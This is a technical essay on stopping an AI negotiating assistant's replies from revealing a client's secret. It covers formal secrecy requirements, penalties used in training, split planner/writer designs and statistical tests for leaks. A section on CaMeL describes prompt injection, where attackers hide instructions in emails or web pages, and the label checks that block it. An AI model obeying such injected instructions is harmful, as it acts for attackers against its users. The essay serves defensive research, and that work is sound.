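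By contrast, no number of observed runs can show that a system violates generalized noninterference. Suppose a tester has seen a client with a rival offer get A and a client without one get B. Generalized noninterference requires that a client with a rival offer could also have got B, and that run may exist however many runs she collects without seeing it. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same holds for possibility-based confidentiality in general, and they call requirements of this kind liveness hyperproperties. They explain that somebody watching a black box can never observe what it is unable to do.

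Some liveness hyperproperties survive every refinement. "Every request eventually gets an answer" does, because it is a trace property. Generalized noninterference is also a liveness hyperproperty, but refinement can break it because a builder can delete the runs it requires.

### Forbidden acts and fixed replies

A list of forbidden acts holds under every refinement and imposes almost no burden, but it does not protect h. The same is true of access control, which Clarkson and Schneider also classify as a trace property. Access control requires every operation to match the rights of whoever requested it. The assistant is allowed to read the client's brief, and access control does not govern how the brief then affects the assistant's choice of greeting.

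Observational determinism does deal with secrets. Clarkson and Schneider take their version from Zdancewic and Myers:

for all t and t′ in T, if t and t′ start in states that look the same to the observer, then the whole runs look the same to her.

Both quantifiers are "for all", and a single pair of runs is enough to show a violation, so this is a safety hyperproperty and refinement preserves it. For the assistant's first reply, with the buyer's bid as the public start, it allows only "always A" and "always B".

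The assistant with the habit fails the requirement, as it should. An assistant that tosses a coin also fails, although it reveals nothing. So does any language model that samples at an ordinary temperature, whether or not its answers depend on h, because it may answer the same bid from the same client with A today and B tomorrow.

One repair is to count the sampler's random numbers as part of the public start. Two runs with the same bid and the same random numbers must then look alike whatever h is, and the coin-tosser passes. For a language model with a fixed sampling procedure, this requirement is equivalent to making each reply equally likely for both kinds of client. If the probabilities match exactly at temperature 1, they also match at every other temperature, because the model's scores for the two kinds of client differ at most by a constant, which cancels. If they match only approximately,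 lowering the temperature magnifies the leak.

Zdancewic and Myers's definition also lets a program leak a secret by stopping, because it treats two runs as alike if one is the beginning of the other. An assistant that sends every buyer the same first reply, and then never writes again if there is a rival offer, would pass. A stricter version also compares whether runs finish. Refinement preserves that version, since it still concerns all pairs of runs, but it is no longer a safety hyperproperty because a buyer waiting for a message can't know that it will never come.

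As Mantel describes it, the 1994 proposal by Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf requires the specification to make the system's behaviour towards the observer completely deterministic. No information can then flow to her, and refinement preserves this. Builders may still remove options on the secret side, such as the order in which the assistant files notes for its own client. Mantel objects that this requirement forbids common forms of parallel processing on the observer's side and limits how abstract a specification can be. The assistant's rule, for example, could no longer permit "any polite reply" and would have to fix the wording at the outset.

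Anyone who wants secrecy under every refinement has to accept something very like this demand, even though it looks excessive. If a system serves both kinds of client and can send more than one reply, then some client with a rival offer can get one reply while some client without one gets a different reply. (If every client without a rival offer gets A, the other reply must go to a client who has one.) In a refinement that keeps only those two runs, the reply reveals h. So the refinements of a system that serves both kinds of client all keep the secret only if the system always sends the same reply.

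### Refinements that nobody could build

That argument treats every subset of a system's runs as a system somebody might build. Murray and Lowe, in *On Refinement−Closed Security Properties and Nondeterministic Compositions*, point out that this fails for systems made of several components, where each component settles its own open choices. Some refinements of the whole system are not possible implementations, because no combination of refined components produces them. A check of a requirement that compares several runs may then report a violation that consists of two runs from incompatible versions of a component.

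Suppose a separate mail program adds the greeting to the assistant's messages and never sees the brief. Its specification allows either greeting, but each finished version will pick one and always use it. The combined specification has all four runs, and it fails observational determinism because of pairs such as (1, A) and (0, B). But those two runs come from different versions of the mail program, one that always picks A and one that always picks B, and no client will ever deal with both.

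Murray and Lowe weaken the requirements so that they ignore such inconsistent pairs, and they adapt the existing automated tests to match. The objection applies wherever something without access to the secret makes the choice. It doesn't apply to the negotiating assistant, whose policy reads the brief, because training could produce any of the rule's nine refinements.

### Approving refinements step by step

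Another approach keeps the weaker requirement and restricts how builders may narrow the system. According to Mantel, Jacob proposed refining a specification until it was almost a program, and only then deleting runs until it was secure for each observer in turn. This process is not guaranteed to end or to leave a useful system. Deleting either run of the two-run assistant, for example, would make it satisfy generalized noninterference but leave one kind of client without a reply.

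Mantel's operators correct each refinement as the builder makes it. His example has three events, which may happen in any order, each at most once. In the sale of the flat, these would be a viewing and a reminder, which the buyer can see, and a rival offer, which she can't. If the builder then decides that a reminder may go out only after a viewing or a rival offer, a buyer who gets a reminder without having had a viewing knows that there is a rival.

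The operators use a record of which states the observer cannot tell apart, taken from the proof that the original system was secure. The buyer cannot tell the state just before a rival offer arrives from the state just after, so the reminder has to be available in both or in neither. Mantel's strict operator removes it from both, so every reminder has to wait for a viewing. His lenient operator removes an option only if the builder asked to remove it from all the states that look alike. Here the builder did not, so the reminder stays available from the start.

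Mantel proves that both operators preserve confidentiality and ordinary trace properties. The operators also depart from the builder's request as little as possible, provided that the request meets some conditions and the record equates no more states than the proof needs. Refinement tends to destroy this minimality, and Mantel leaves open how to restore it efficiently. With several observers, a correction made for one can undo the secrecy established against another, so he extends the method to handle all observers at once.

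The operators can give strange results. Suppose a builder asks for the assistant with the habit, which means removing B for clients with a rival offer and A for clients without one. The strict operator removes both replies for everybody, leaving the assistant with no reply to send, while the lenient operator removes neither. Mantel acknowledges that the lenient operator may reject a refinement entirely, and Heisel and colleagues complain that the operators' changes are hard to predict and may be hard to implement. The operators also take into account only which events are possible, not how likely they are. If a policy sends A to 99% of clients with a rival offer and to 1% of the others, both replies remain possible for everybody, so the operators would leave it unchanged.

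Heisel and colleagues leave the builder free and test the result, probabilities included. In their method, the window of an abstract specification contains what an outsider is allowed to see, and the window of the concrete system contains what the builder cannot hide from her. Suppose the assistant's abstract window shows only that a polite reply went out, while the concrete window shows its text. Take any two runs r and s that look alike through the abstract window. The refinement preserves confidentiality if, for every observation o that the concrete window can show,

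P(o | r) = P(o | s).

The assistant may send A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, provided it does so for both kinds of client. Heisel and colleagues show that this condition is necessary and sufficient. If o were more likely under r than under s, seeing it would make r more probable. If o is equally likely under both, seeing it does not change the probability of either.

In their example of messages sent over an untrusted network, the specification lets an outsider see only each message's length, but on the real network she sees the whole encrypted text. The condition requires that any two messages of the same length be equally likely to produce any given encrypted text. It holds if exactly one key turns a given message into a given encrypted text and the sender picks each key with equal probability. The outsider then learns nothing about the message beyond its length.

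They also prove that a chain of approved steps is itself an approved step. But every step needs its own check, because replacing a random key with a fixed one is a refinement in the ordinary sense and still destroys secrecy. (Clarkson and Schneider likewise note that perfect encryption, as a hyperproperty, is not subset-closed.) Everything outside the window counts as secret, so forgetting to list something makes the specification too strict but doesn't cause a leak.

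Morgan's *How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (2009) builds secrecy into the definition of refinement. Each outcome of a program consists of a visible value v, a hidden value h and a "shadow" H, the set of hidden values that an observer must still consider possible. A program refines a specification if, for every outcome (v, h, H₁) of the program, the specification has an outcome (v, h, H₂) with H₂ ⊆ H₁. The program must therefore leave the observer at least as ignorant of the secret as the specification does.

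Suppose the specification picks A or B without looking at h, which can be 0 or 1. Every outcome then has the shadow {0, 1}. The assistant with the habit picks A when h is 1 and B when h is 0, so its outcomes are (A, 1, {1}) and (B, 0, {0}). Neither shadow contains {0, 1}, so this assistant does not refine the specification. An assistant that always picks A does refine it, because its shadow is still {0, 1}.

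Morgan reached this definition by discarding simpler ones. One compared visible values, hidden values and shadows separately. It could not distinguish a program that secretly sets h to 0 or 1 and publishes h from one that does the same but publishes 1 − h, since both show 0 or 1 and both reveal h. But if a later step adds h to the published value, the first program shows 0 or 2 and the second always shows 1. Programmers must be able to replace one part of a system with its refinement without breaking the rest, so Morgan's definition compares all three together.

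The shadow model assumes a very capable observer, who steps through the program, sees which branch it takes and remembers every earlier visible value. A program that tests h reveals it, even if both branches do nothing. Applying the model to a neural network would require treating the whole computation of a reply as a single step that she can't see inside. A shadow also contains the possible values of h but not their probabilities. A policy that sends A to 99% of one kind of client and 1% of the other therefore leaves the shadow {0, 1} after every reply, and it counts as a refinement.

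### Choosing among programs

Researchers in Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* solve the problem with pop-refinement, where "pop" stands for "predicates over programs". A specification becomes a condition on whole programs, and refining it means replacing it with a stricter condition.

For the assistant, the condition might be that every reply is A or B and that the buyer can receive the same replies whatever h is. Three of the nine systems meet it: always A, always B, and either reply for either kind of client. A builder may remove systems from this list, but she may not remove runs from a listed system unless the result is also on the list, so any system she ends up with keeps h secret. This kind of refinement preserves even generalized noninterference. McIver and Morgan's secure specification was already a list of this kind.

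The method can also express limits on memory use and on leaks through low-level interfaces. The researchers describe their examples as simple. One of them, which they developed in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, involves a hyperproperty.

Secrecy is preserved here almost by definition, and the hard part is proving that the finished program is on the list. Any later change produces a different program, which needs its own proof. Even changing the assistant's temperature from 1 to 0 produces a different program. If the specification tolerated a leak of a thousandth of a bit per reply, the model whose scores differ by 0.01 would be on the list at temperature 1 and off it at temperature 0.

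### When the system shows more than the specification describes

Builders also add detail that the specification left out, which can make even a "for all" requirement lose its value. In Lamport and Schneider's example, the specification describes the characters on a screen and the implementation describes its pixels. Comparing the two requires a translation from pixels to characters. If every quantifier in a requirement is "for all", the translated requirement also holds for the pixels.

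They warn that the translated requirement may not be useful. Generalized noninterference is informative about security only if the secret and public data together account for the system's whole state. This can hold for the characters but not the pixels, because the translation may ignore some detail.

The assistant's rule has the same weakness, because it describes replies only as A or B. An assistant that always sends A, after a minute if there is a rival offer and after an hour if there isn't, satisfies observational determinism at the level of the rule, but the buyer can infer h from the delay. Reply length can also reveal a secret, as it did in Fairoze and colleagues' tests. For requirements of this kind, describing everything the observer can see matters at least as much as picking a form that survives refinement.

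### Which of these could training respect?

Training searches a space of policies and returns one of them, rather than removing individual runs from a set. Of all these styles, pop-refinement is the closest to training. If every policy in the space keeps the secret, the trained policy does too. If only some do, the developers have to make the score depend on the requirement, and how well they can do that varies with the requirement's form.

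A score for single transcripts can enforce a ban, at least approximately, but observational determinism needs a score for pairs of transcripts. The policy could answer the same bid under two briefs that differ only in h, and lose reward when the replies differ. An assistant that always sends A would never lose any. The coin-tosser's replies would differ 50% of the time, and those of an assistant that sends the habitual reply 73% of the time would differ 61% of the time. Because this score mostly penalises variety, training would push the policy towards a fixed reply. If both runs use the same random numbers, the coin-tosser's replies never differ, while those of the 73% assistant still differ 46% of the time. The score then penalises dependence on h but not harmless variety.

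Requirements about what is possible give training nothing to work with, because a sampling model satisfies them from the start.

| Style of specification | What it requires of the two replies | Does it survive refinement? | Main cost | Could training respect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | No reply mentions another offer | Yes | Does not protect h | Yes, with a filter or a score for single transcripts |
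| Observational determinism | The same bid always gets the same reply | Yes | Rejects harmless variety and any model that samples | Yes, with a score for pairs of runs, at the cost of variety |
| The same, with random numbers counted as public | The same bid and random numbers get the same reply whatever h is | Yes | Needs control of the random numbers | Approximately, with a score for pairs that share random numbers |
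| Determinism written into the specification | The rule names one reply | Yes | The writer must settle every wording in advance | Yes, but training has no wording left to choose |
| Operators that correct each refinement | A reply stays available to both kinds of client or to neither | Only under corrected refinements | May silence the system or refuse the change; ignores probabilities | Not usefully, since training rarely removes a possibility |
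| Equal probability of each observation | Each reply is equally likely for both kinds of client | Only under refinements that pass the test | Every step needs a new check | Approximately, with a penalty on the difference |
| Refinement that may not reduce ignorance | No reply rules out a value of h that the specification left open | Only under refinements of this kind | Ignores probabilities | Not usefully, since a sampling model passes by default |
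| A list of allowed programs | The assistant is one of the three systems that hide h | Yes, when refinement means shortening the list | Somebody must prove that the final program is on the list | Yes, if the search covers only policies on the list |

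## Can confidentiality be built into the policy or its training?

A list of allowed programs helps the client only if something ensures that the trained assistant behaves like one of them. The surest method is to have a component that never receives h make the choices the specification leaves open. For example, developers could split the assistant into a planner and a writer. The planner reads the client's brief and decides the substance of each reply, such as the next asking price. The writer receives that price and the buyer's messages, but not the brief, and composes the text. Given the same price and messages, the writer behaves the same way whether or not the seller has a rival offer.

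Training can't undo this, because the writer has no information about the secret to use, however strongly the reward favours using it. An informed choice never earns less than a blind one, and in the two-reply example keeping the secret lowers the client's reward by 0.005.

The writer's other inputs may still carry traces of h. If W stands for everything the writer receives, and its random numbers have nothing to do with h, then

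I(reply; h) ≤ I(W; h),

where I is the information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another. Suppose W is the client's deadline, which is short for 70% of clients with a rival offer and for 40% of the others. If the two kinds of client are equally common, the deadline carries 0.067 bit about h. The writer's text can never reveal more than that, whether it sends one reply or a thousand. An entropy bonus sets no such ceiling, so its small leaks add up from reply to reply.

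The price is a wider channel because a planner that picks among 16 prices can reveal up to four bits about the brief in each message, and it has to read the brief to do its job. Splitting the assistant narrows the problem from every possible wording to one number, but it doesn't settle how much that number should be allowed to reveal.

Telling a single model to ignore h does not replace the split, because h is still in the model's input. A firmer instruction can increase the leak, as it did in Fairoze and colleagues' tests.

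### Schedulers that see only what the observer sees

Theorists of anonymity met a similar problem in protocols with several participants. Andrés (2011), in *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems*, calls it full-information scheduling. One of his applications is the dining cryptographers puzzle, in which three cryptographers learn that somebody has paid for their dinner and want to know whether it was one of them, without finding out which one. Each pair tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins she sees are the same or different, but a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of them paid, without revealing which one.

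But a scheduler has to set the order in which the cryptographers speak. If it has access to everything, including who paid, it could always have the payer speak first, and the order would then reveal the payer despite the coin tosses.

Andrés changes the definition of a scheduler to exclude this, and he gives several definitions of anonymity for attackers of different power. The idea behind an admissible scheduler is that it may use only what an outsider could see as well. If two histories r and s look alike from outside, the scheduler σ has to choose alike:

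obs(r) = obs(s) implies σ(r) = σ(s).

The writer in the split assistant meets this condition if it reads only the public conversation. (For a writer that samples its replies, the probabilities have to match instead of the choices.)

It is harder to keep the chooser from seeing the secret when the secret changes which actions are possible. Suppose the buyer asks to see the flat on Thursday afternoon, when the rival has already booked a viewing. A chooser that sees only the public conversation may say yes. The system must then break the promise or change the answer to no, and the buyer will notice. If the chooser instead receives a list of free slots, it can infer something about the rival from the list. A shield that removes unsafe actions from the policy's options causes the same problem whenever the secret affects which actions are unsafe.

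The developers can make the options identical for every client, for example by reserving Tuesday and Friday mornings for this buyer whatever other buyers want. This leaves the client with some empty mornings, and it works only if the developers foresee every way a rival offer could limit the assistant.

### Charging for each bit

Where a policy has to read h, developers can charge it for letting h affect its choices. A common tool in reinforcement learning is a penalty on the distance between the policy π and a fixed reference policy ρ. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

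KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ_a π(a) log₂ [π(a) / ρ(a)],

which is zero if the two policies send every reply equally often, and grows as π sends replies that are rare under ρ.

Suppose that ρ doesn't see h, and let m(a) = Σ_h P(h) π(a | h) be how often the assistant sends reply a overall. The average penalty across clients is

Σ_h P(h) Σ_a π(a | h) log₂ [π(a | h) / ρ(a)].

Multiplying and dividing the fraction by m(a) splits the logarithm into two parts:

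Σ_h P(h) Σ_a π(a | h) log₂ [π(a | h) / m(a)] + Σ_a m(a) log₂ [m(a) / ρ(a)].

The penalty is the sum of the leakage, which is the information the reply carries about h, and the KL divergence between the assistant's overall behaviour and the reference. This divergence can't be negative, so the penalty is at least as large as the leakage, and keeping the penalty small keeps the leakage small.

The argument needs ρ(a) to be the same for every h. The following table applies the penalty to an assistant that sends the habitual reply 73% of the time, and to one that tosses a coin:

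| Assistant | Reference | Penalty | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% habit | Even split, doesn't see h | 0.16 bit | 0.16 bit |
| 73% habit | Reply A 90% of the time, doesn't see h | 0.90 bit | 0.16 bit |
| 73% habit | Reads the brief and has the same habit | 0 | 0.16 bit |
| Coin toss | Reads the brief and has the 73% habit | 0.17 bit | 0 |

If the reference is given the brief and has the leaking habit, an assistant with the same habit incurs no penalty. The coin-tosser, which leaks nothing, is penalized for differing from the reference, so the penalty pushes it towards the leak. In language-model training, the reference is usually the model from before reinforcement learning, given the same prompt, and it may already leak a good deal, as the base version of OLMo did.

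Developers can make a blind reference by running the same model on the brief with h removed. The reference's input still includes the deadline, so they have to account for that too. The total leak is then at most 0.067 bit plus the penalty. Cundy and Ermon's penalty targets the leakage term directly and leaves out the second part of the sum. But computing the leakage exactly requires m(a), which for a language model means averaging over all the briefs that clients might write. The blind reference needs only one extra pass through the model.

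The entropy bonus is a special case of this penalty in which the reference sends every reply equally often. That reference does not depend on h, but because it sends each insult as often as each polite reply, a thousand forbidden replies made up 2.3% of the assistant's output when the bonus had weight 0.1. With the same weight and a reference that also does not depend on h but sends forbidden replies only 0.1% of the time in total, their share would fall to about one in 20 million.

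As long as the buyer's own messages add no information about h, the leakage of a conversation is the sum of the penalties on its replies, each measured given everything before it. A policy with an average penalty of 0.001 bit per reply therefore leaks at most 0.2 bit over 200 replies, and a buyer who starts with even odds can then guess h correctly at most about 76% of the time. This bound holds only at the sampling temperature the developers used to measure the penalty.

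Consistency training applies nearly the same idea to pairs of prompts. Developers write two prompts that differ only in a cue that shouldn't matter and reward the model for answering both alike. For the assistant, the cue would be h, and its answer to the brief without h could serve as the target for its answer to the brief with h. Training on samples of the blind answer minimises a KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the blind answer to the informed one, so the identity above doesn't apply exactly. Either divergence is zero only when the two answers have the same distribution.

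The method fits poorly if the cue should matter, as h does for the price. The developers could still put the same price into both prompts and train only the wording to match.

It also conflicts with the rule "never output h". A model that matches its blind answers perfectly will write its own code as often as any other number, and so will sometimes break the rule. If the developers also punish such breaches, the model will probably learn to leave out its code. For a two-digit code, doing so adds only 0.0145 bit of KL penalty per number, which an ordinary punishment will easily outweigh.

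### Optimising for secrecy in small worlds

The KL penalty applies to everything a policy does, even if the observer sees only part of it. Shi and colleagues, whose robot tried to hide its starting cell, instead measure what the observer can work out from her sensors. They maximise H(Z | Y), the uncertainty in bits that remains about a secret Z after she sees the readings Y, while keeping the average return V at or above a minimum ζ.

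Their algorithm adjusts the policy to increase H + λ(V − ζ). It raises the weight λ when the return is too low and lowers it when the return is higher than necessary. They prove that this converges to a local optimum under standard assumptions. Because the objective assumes an observer who knows both the policy and the model of the world, training doesn't have to wait for a simulated buyer to discover the assistant's habit.

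A policy may need memory to hide well. In one of their examples, an agent can wait or move. Moving takes it at random to one of two rooms, where it stays, and a sensor there has a 50% chance of detecting it at each step. After two steps, the observer tries to tell whether the agent is in the first room. A policy without memory, which has the same chance of waiting at each step, leaves her at most about 0.41 bit of uncertainty. A policy that always waits once and then moves leaves her 0.5 bit, because the sensors get only one chance to detect the agent.

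In a grid world, the robot had 12 steps and had to earn an average return of at least 0.3. Five sensors watched parts of the grid, and each missed the robot 30% of the time. The secret was whether the robot finished in one of the marked cells. The trained policy left the observer with 0.888 bit of uncertainty out of a possible one, and earned 0.313. The robot wandered between the sensors' ranges to confuse the observer, although it could have earned more by staying at a goal.

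Their example with a seven-state graph and five steps shows more clearly how much reward the agent gives up for secrecy. The agent hides how far it has got with a task. One goal gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0.1, but the observer sees the better one clearly, so the agent has to settle for the other. The observer guessed the agent's progress wrongly 38.4% of the time, compared with only about 20% for agents trained with an ordinary entropy bonus.

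These methods are far from working on a language model. Shi and colleagues' policy is a table with one number for every state-action pair. The exact calculation sums over every sequence of readings the observer might get. With five sensors, there are six possible readings at each step, including "nothing seen", so 12 steps allow about 2.2 billion sequences. They estimate the sum from samples when it gets too long, and they call scaling an open challenge.

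Udupa, Shi and Fu (2025), in *Synthesis of Dynamic Masks for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Stochastic Systems*, leave the system's behaviour unchanged and control what the observer receives. They mention fitness apps that expose where their users go. An app's maker can't reasonably tell users to avoid certain places, but it can withhold some of the data. Their "mask" is a policy that decides at each step which sensor readings to release, maximising the observer's uncertainty within a budget. In their example with four sensors, the mask can hide one sensor at a time. Hiding a sensor uses 10 units of the budget for most sensors and at most 30, and keeping the same one hidden uses half as much.

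A mask's own choices can depend on the secret. If a mask hides a camera only when somebody is about to pass it, the blackout reveals that somebody is coming. Udupa and colleagues allow for this by assuming the observer knows how the mask works, and in the example she can also see which sensor it is hiding.

Planning can replace learning when the environment is small enough to write down in full. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Pontiggia, Macák and colleagues, 2025) presents PHSynt, a tool that searches for policies maximising the probability that several runs stand in a required relation. One task is to hide where an agent started. PHSynt looks for a single policy under which two agents starting from different cells either both reach the target at the same moment or both fail at the same moment.

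The tool first solves an easier problem, in which a single controller sees both runs. This gives an upper bound on what any policy can achieve. If the controller's choices in one run depend on where the other agent is, no separate agent could act that way. PHSynt then divides the set of policies into smaller sets that exclude the conflict, and it tries again. On this task it found:

| Grid | States of one agent | Random policy | Best policy found | Upper bound |
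|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 22 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 12 × 7 | 78 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 15 × 9 | 160 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 19 × 11 | 216 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

The result for the smallest grid required a policy with one bit of memory. The probabilities are low partly because every move can fail at random. In a related task, two agents had to stay in the same region of the grid at every step, so that an observer who saw only the region couldn't tell them apart. The best probability on the largest model of that task, with 540 states per agent, was 0.01.

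These numbers don't measure leakage, so a policy that leaks nothing can score badly. If a policy's arrival time is random and has the same distribution from either starting cell, an observer who sees the arrival learns nothing about the start. But two independent runs will rarely arrive together, so the policy gets a low score. For the same reason, a score for pairs of replies penalises an assistant that chooses its replies by tossing a coin.

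Pontiggia and colleagues also test noninterference, but only on the smallest grid, because the formula compares four runs at once, which already requires a combined model of about 51,000 states. Their tool found policies under which an intruder can affect whether another agent reaches the goal first, with probability 0.69. This exposes a weakness but doesn't provide a policy that resists it. They prove that the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, and call the growth of the combined model a major limitation.

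Hsu and colleagues avoid the combined model by learning from samples. They start with a formula such as "for every path of the first agent, there is a path of the second agent such that both reach their goals without colliding". They replace "there is" with a function that takes the first agent's path and returns one for the second, and train a neural network to act as that function. They also turn the formula into a score, which ordinary reinforcement learning maximises. Reaching a goal scores 1 minus the distance to it, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "always" takes the lowest score over time.

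None of their tasks involves a secret, but one comparison shows the limits of enforcing a requirement through a score. Two agents had to cross four maps without colliding. On one map, agents trained with the formula needed 11.9 steps on average, against 75.2 for agents behind a shield. But they collided 0.53 times per run on average, while the shielded agents never did. Agents trained with neither the formula nor a shield collided 0.28 times. The results vary too much between runs to conclude that the formula made collisions more likely, but it didn't prevent them. A score for secrecy would presumably also discourage leaks without ruling them out.

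Secrecy formulas that require some run to exist cause a further problem. Generalized noninterference requires a third run, and given this formula, Hsu and colleagues' method would train a separate policy to produce that run. That policy could send A to a client without a rival offer, but this doesn't protect anybody if the assistant actually in use never does so.

Their method also needs each agent to see the whole state of the world during training. *HyPOLE* (2026) extends this kind of training to agents that see only part of the state, which is closer to the position of the buyer and the assistant.

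### Tracking what an agent has read

An agent that reads mail, opens files and sends messages takes many steps, and h can enter any of them. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses a program outside the model to track information. It is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read.

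*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address, but can't send instructions back to the privileged model. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, such as sending an email, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

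According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt-injection attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. However, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to systems of several agents, says that the restrictions reduce usefulness somewhat and predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

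The labels used to stop injected instructions can also help hide h. Suppose the client's brief is labelled "client only". A cautious tracker treats a model's output as dependent on everything the model has read, because nobody can tell which words of the brief affected which words of the reply. Every reply by a model that has read the brief then inherits the label, and the policy blocks it from being sent to the buyer. This closes the channel through A and B, but it also stops the assistant from answering the buyer unless a model that hasn't read the brief writes the reply, as in the split assistant.

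The label has to depend only on where a value came from. The brief carries the same label whether or not it mentions a rival, so the buyer learns nothing about h from a refusal. The filter that replaced forbidden drafts with B leaked h because it acted only when there was a rival offer.

A plan can leak even if every value in it has the right label. For example, a plan might send A if the brief mentions a rival and B otherwise. Both messages are public constants, so a label check allows either one, but the choice between them reveals h. Classical information-flow tools handle this by treating everything inside a branch that depends on a secret as private, including which message it sends.

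The privileged model can also make the choice before the program runs. In the design that *CaMeLoT* describes, labels belong to the values that the interpreter handles, and the privileged model writes the plan after reading the request. If the client mentions the rival offer in the request, the model can write reply A into the plan, which will then contain no private value and no suspicious branch. Developers who want to hide h from the buyer would have to keep it out of the request, for instance by putting it in a file that only the quarantined model opens. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal-logic checks of plans before they run, but checking one plan can't show that the model would have written the same plan for a client without a rival offer.

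Any useful assistant will also need exceptions. If the developers let the asking price through, the tracker can at best guarantee that the buyer learns nothing beyond what she can infer from the prices, provided that the number and timing of the messages don't depend on the brief either. The planner still reads h when it sets the price. A KL penalty is easier to apply to that choice than to whole replies, because the price comes from a short list and the developers can calculate how often a planner that can't see h would pick each one.

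## How can a trained policy be tested for dependence on a secret?

Whether developers split the assistant, penalise leaks or only write a firmer instruction, they need to check whether the replies still depend on h. They can't do this by reading transcripts, because no transcript contains the reply the same buyer would have got if the client's secret had been different. A large archive helps only if it includes clients who are alike except for the rival offer, and such clients are rare.

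The tester can create the missing conversation by running the policy twice with the same bid, deadline and asking price, changing only h. The tester then compares the replies.

### Two copies of one system

Computer scientists call the formal version of this idea self-composition. Clarkson and Schneider credit Barthe and colleagues with the construction, and Terauchi and Aiken with extending it to a wider class of requirements. To check a program P, one makes a copy P′ with every variable renamed (x becomes x′) and runs P and then P′ as a single program. If the public variables of the two copies are equal at the start, they must be equal at the end, whatever the secret variables contain.

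For example, suppose P sets the public variable v to the remainder of h divided by 2. If the combined program starts with h = 2 and h′ = 3, it ends with v = 0 and v′ = 1. This single run shows the violation, although neither half would show it alone.

Clarkson and Schneider generalise this to any number of copies. They call a requirement k-safety if k unfinished runs are always enough to refute it. They prove that for every such requirement there is an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side that holds exactly when the system meets the requirement. Observational determinism needs two copies. The ban on releasing all k pieces of a stored secret needs k copies, and no fixed number is enough if the ban has to hold for every possible number of pieces. Their result does not cover generalized noninterference, because no number of runs can refute that requirement.

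A proof about the copies has to cover every combination of their states, so PHSynt could test noninterference only on its smallest grid. Nobody can examine a language model's states this way, but a tester can still run pairs of conversations and look for differences, which gives evidence rather than a proof.

### When the policy samples

If the assistant always gave the same reply to the same input, a single pair of briefs that differed only in h and got different replies would prove that it uses h. But a model that samples can give different replies to identical briefs. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore draw k replies to each of two prompts and run a permutation test. They pool the 2k replies, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large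 as the split by prompt does. If changing the prompt had no effect, the split by prompt should look like any of the random ones.

The number of runs depends on the size of the leak. Let p₁ be the probability of reply A when there is a rival offer and p₀ the probability when there is none. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of catching a real leak, the tester needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

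runs for each value of h. The table applies this to the assistants that an entropy bonus produced when the two replies earned 1.00 and 0.99. (For the strongest habit the formula gives 24, but it is too optimistic for small samples, and 30 is safer.)

| Probability of the better reply | Runs for each value of h | Pairs, if both runs share random numbers | Replies an observer needs to be right about h 95% of the time |
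|---|---|---|---|
| 0.731 | 30 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.525 | 2,600 | 59 | 1,100 |
| 0.5025 | 260,000 | 600 | 108,000 |

The third column is for a tester who runs the model herself and can use the same random numbers in both runs. Any difference between the outputs then comes from h, so one difference is enough to show dependence. If the leak is ten times smaller, she needs ten times as many pairs of runs, whereas a tester who compares frequencies needs a hundred times as many runs. If she can also read the model's scores, she doesn't need to sample for a choice as simple as "Thank" or "Many", because the scores give the probability of each under both briefs.

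An outsider testing a commercial service usually has neither option, which gives the observer an advantage. The observer has to learn only once which reply goes with which kind of client. After that, she needs fewer replies than the tester, because she only has to decide which kind of client she is observing, while the tester has to establish that a pattern exists.

A test with 100 runs for each value of h would detect the 0.525 habit only about 11% of the time, not much above its 5% false-alarm rate. A buyer who had seen 180 replies influenced by the same h would guess it correctly 75% of the time. As a rough rule, for every reply the observer might collect, the tester needs two and a half runs at each value of h.

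Reporting the largest leak consistent with the data would be better than reporting a pass. Even if 2,600 runs for each value of h produce exactly the same share of A, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends to 0.027. With a difference that large, a buyer could guess h correctly 65% of the time after 200 replies.

The assistant also has to answer more than one message, and if the tester checks 100 buyer messages separately, about five of the tests will give false alarms if nothing leaks. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests and drawing more replies to compensate. For the 0.525 habit, this doubles the runs to about 5,200 for each value of h and each message, or about a million replies in total. That would cost about $14,000 at the price Fairoze and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 4.6.

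### When replies are free text

Real replies aren't labelled A or B, so the tester has to decide what counts as a difference. Rauba and colleagues convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and score how similar pairs of replies are. They compared GPT-4's answers to a healthcare question with and without an instruction to act in some role. The answers shifted detectably for the roles of comedian and conference reviewer, but not for any of four medical roles. They also found changes harder to detect in longer prompts, like those of real assistants.

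Rauba and colleagues designed their test to ignore rewordings that keep the meaning. This suits checking medical advice but not checking for leaked secrets, because A and B mean the same thing and the choice between them leaks the secret. They state that a pass means only that the test detected no shift in the similarity scores, not that the two distributions of text are identical.

The comparison can also miss a leak because it compares the similarity of replies within the first group only with the similarity between the groups. For example, an assistant might toss a coin to decide whether to send A when there is no rival, but always send A when there is one. Two replies from the no-rival group then match half the time, and so do two replies from different groups. The expected difference is therefore zero, however many replies the tester draws. Repeating the test with the briefs swapped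 reveals the leak, because two replies from the rival group always match.

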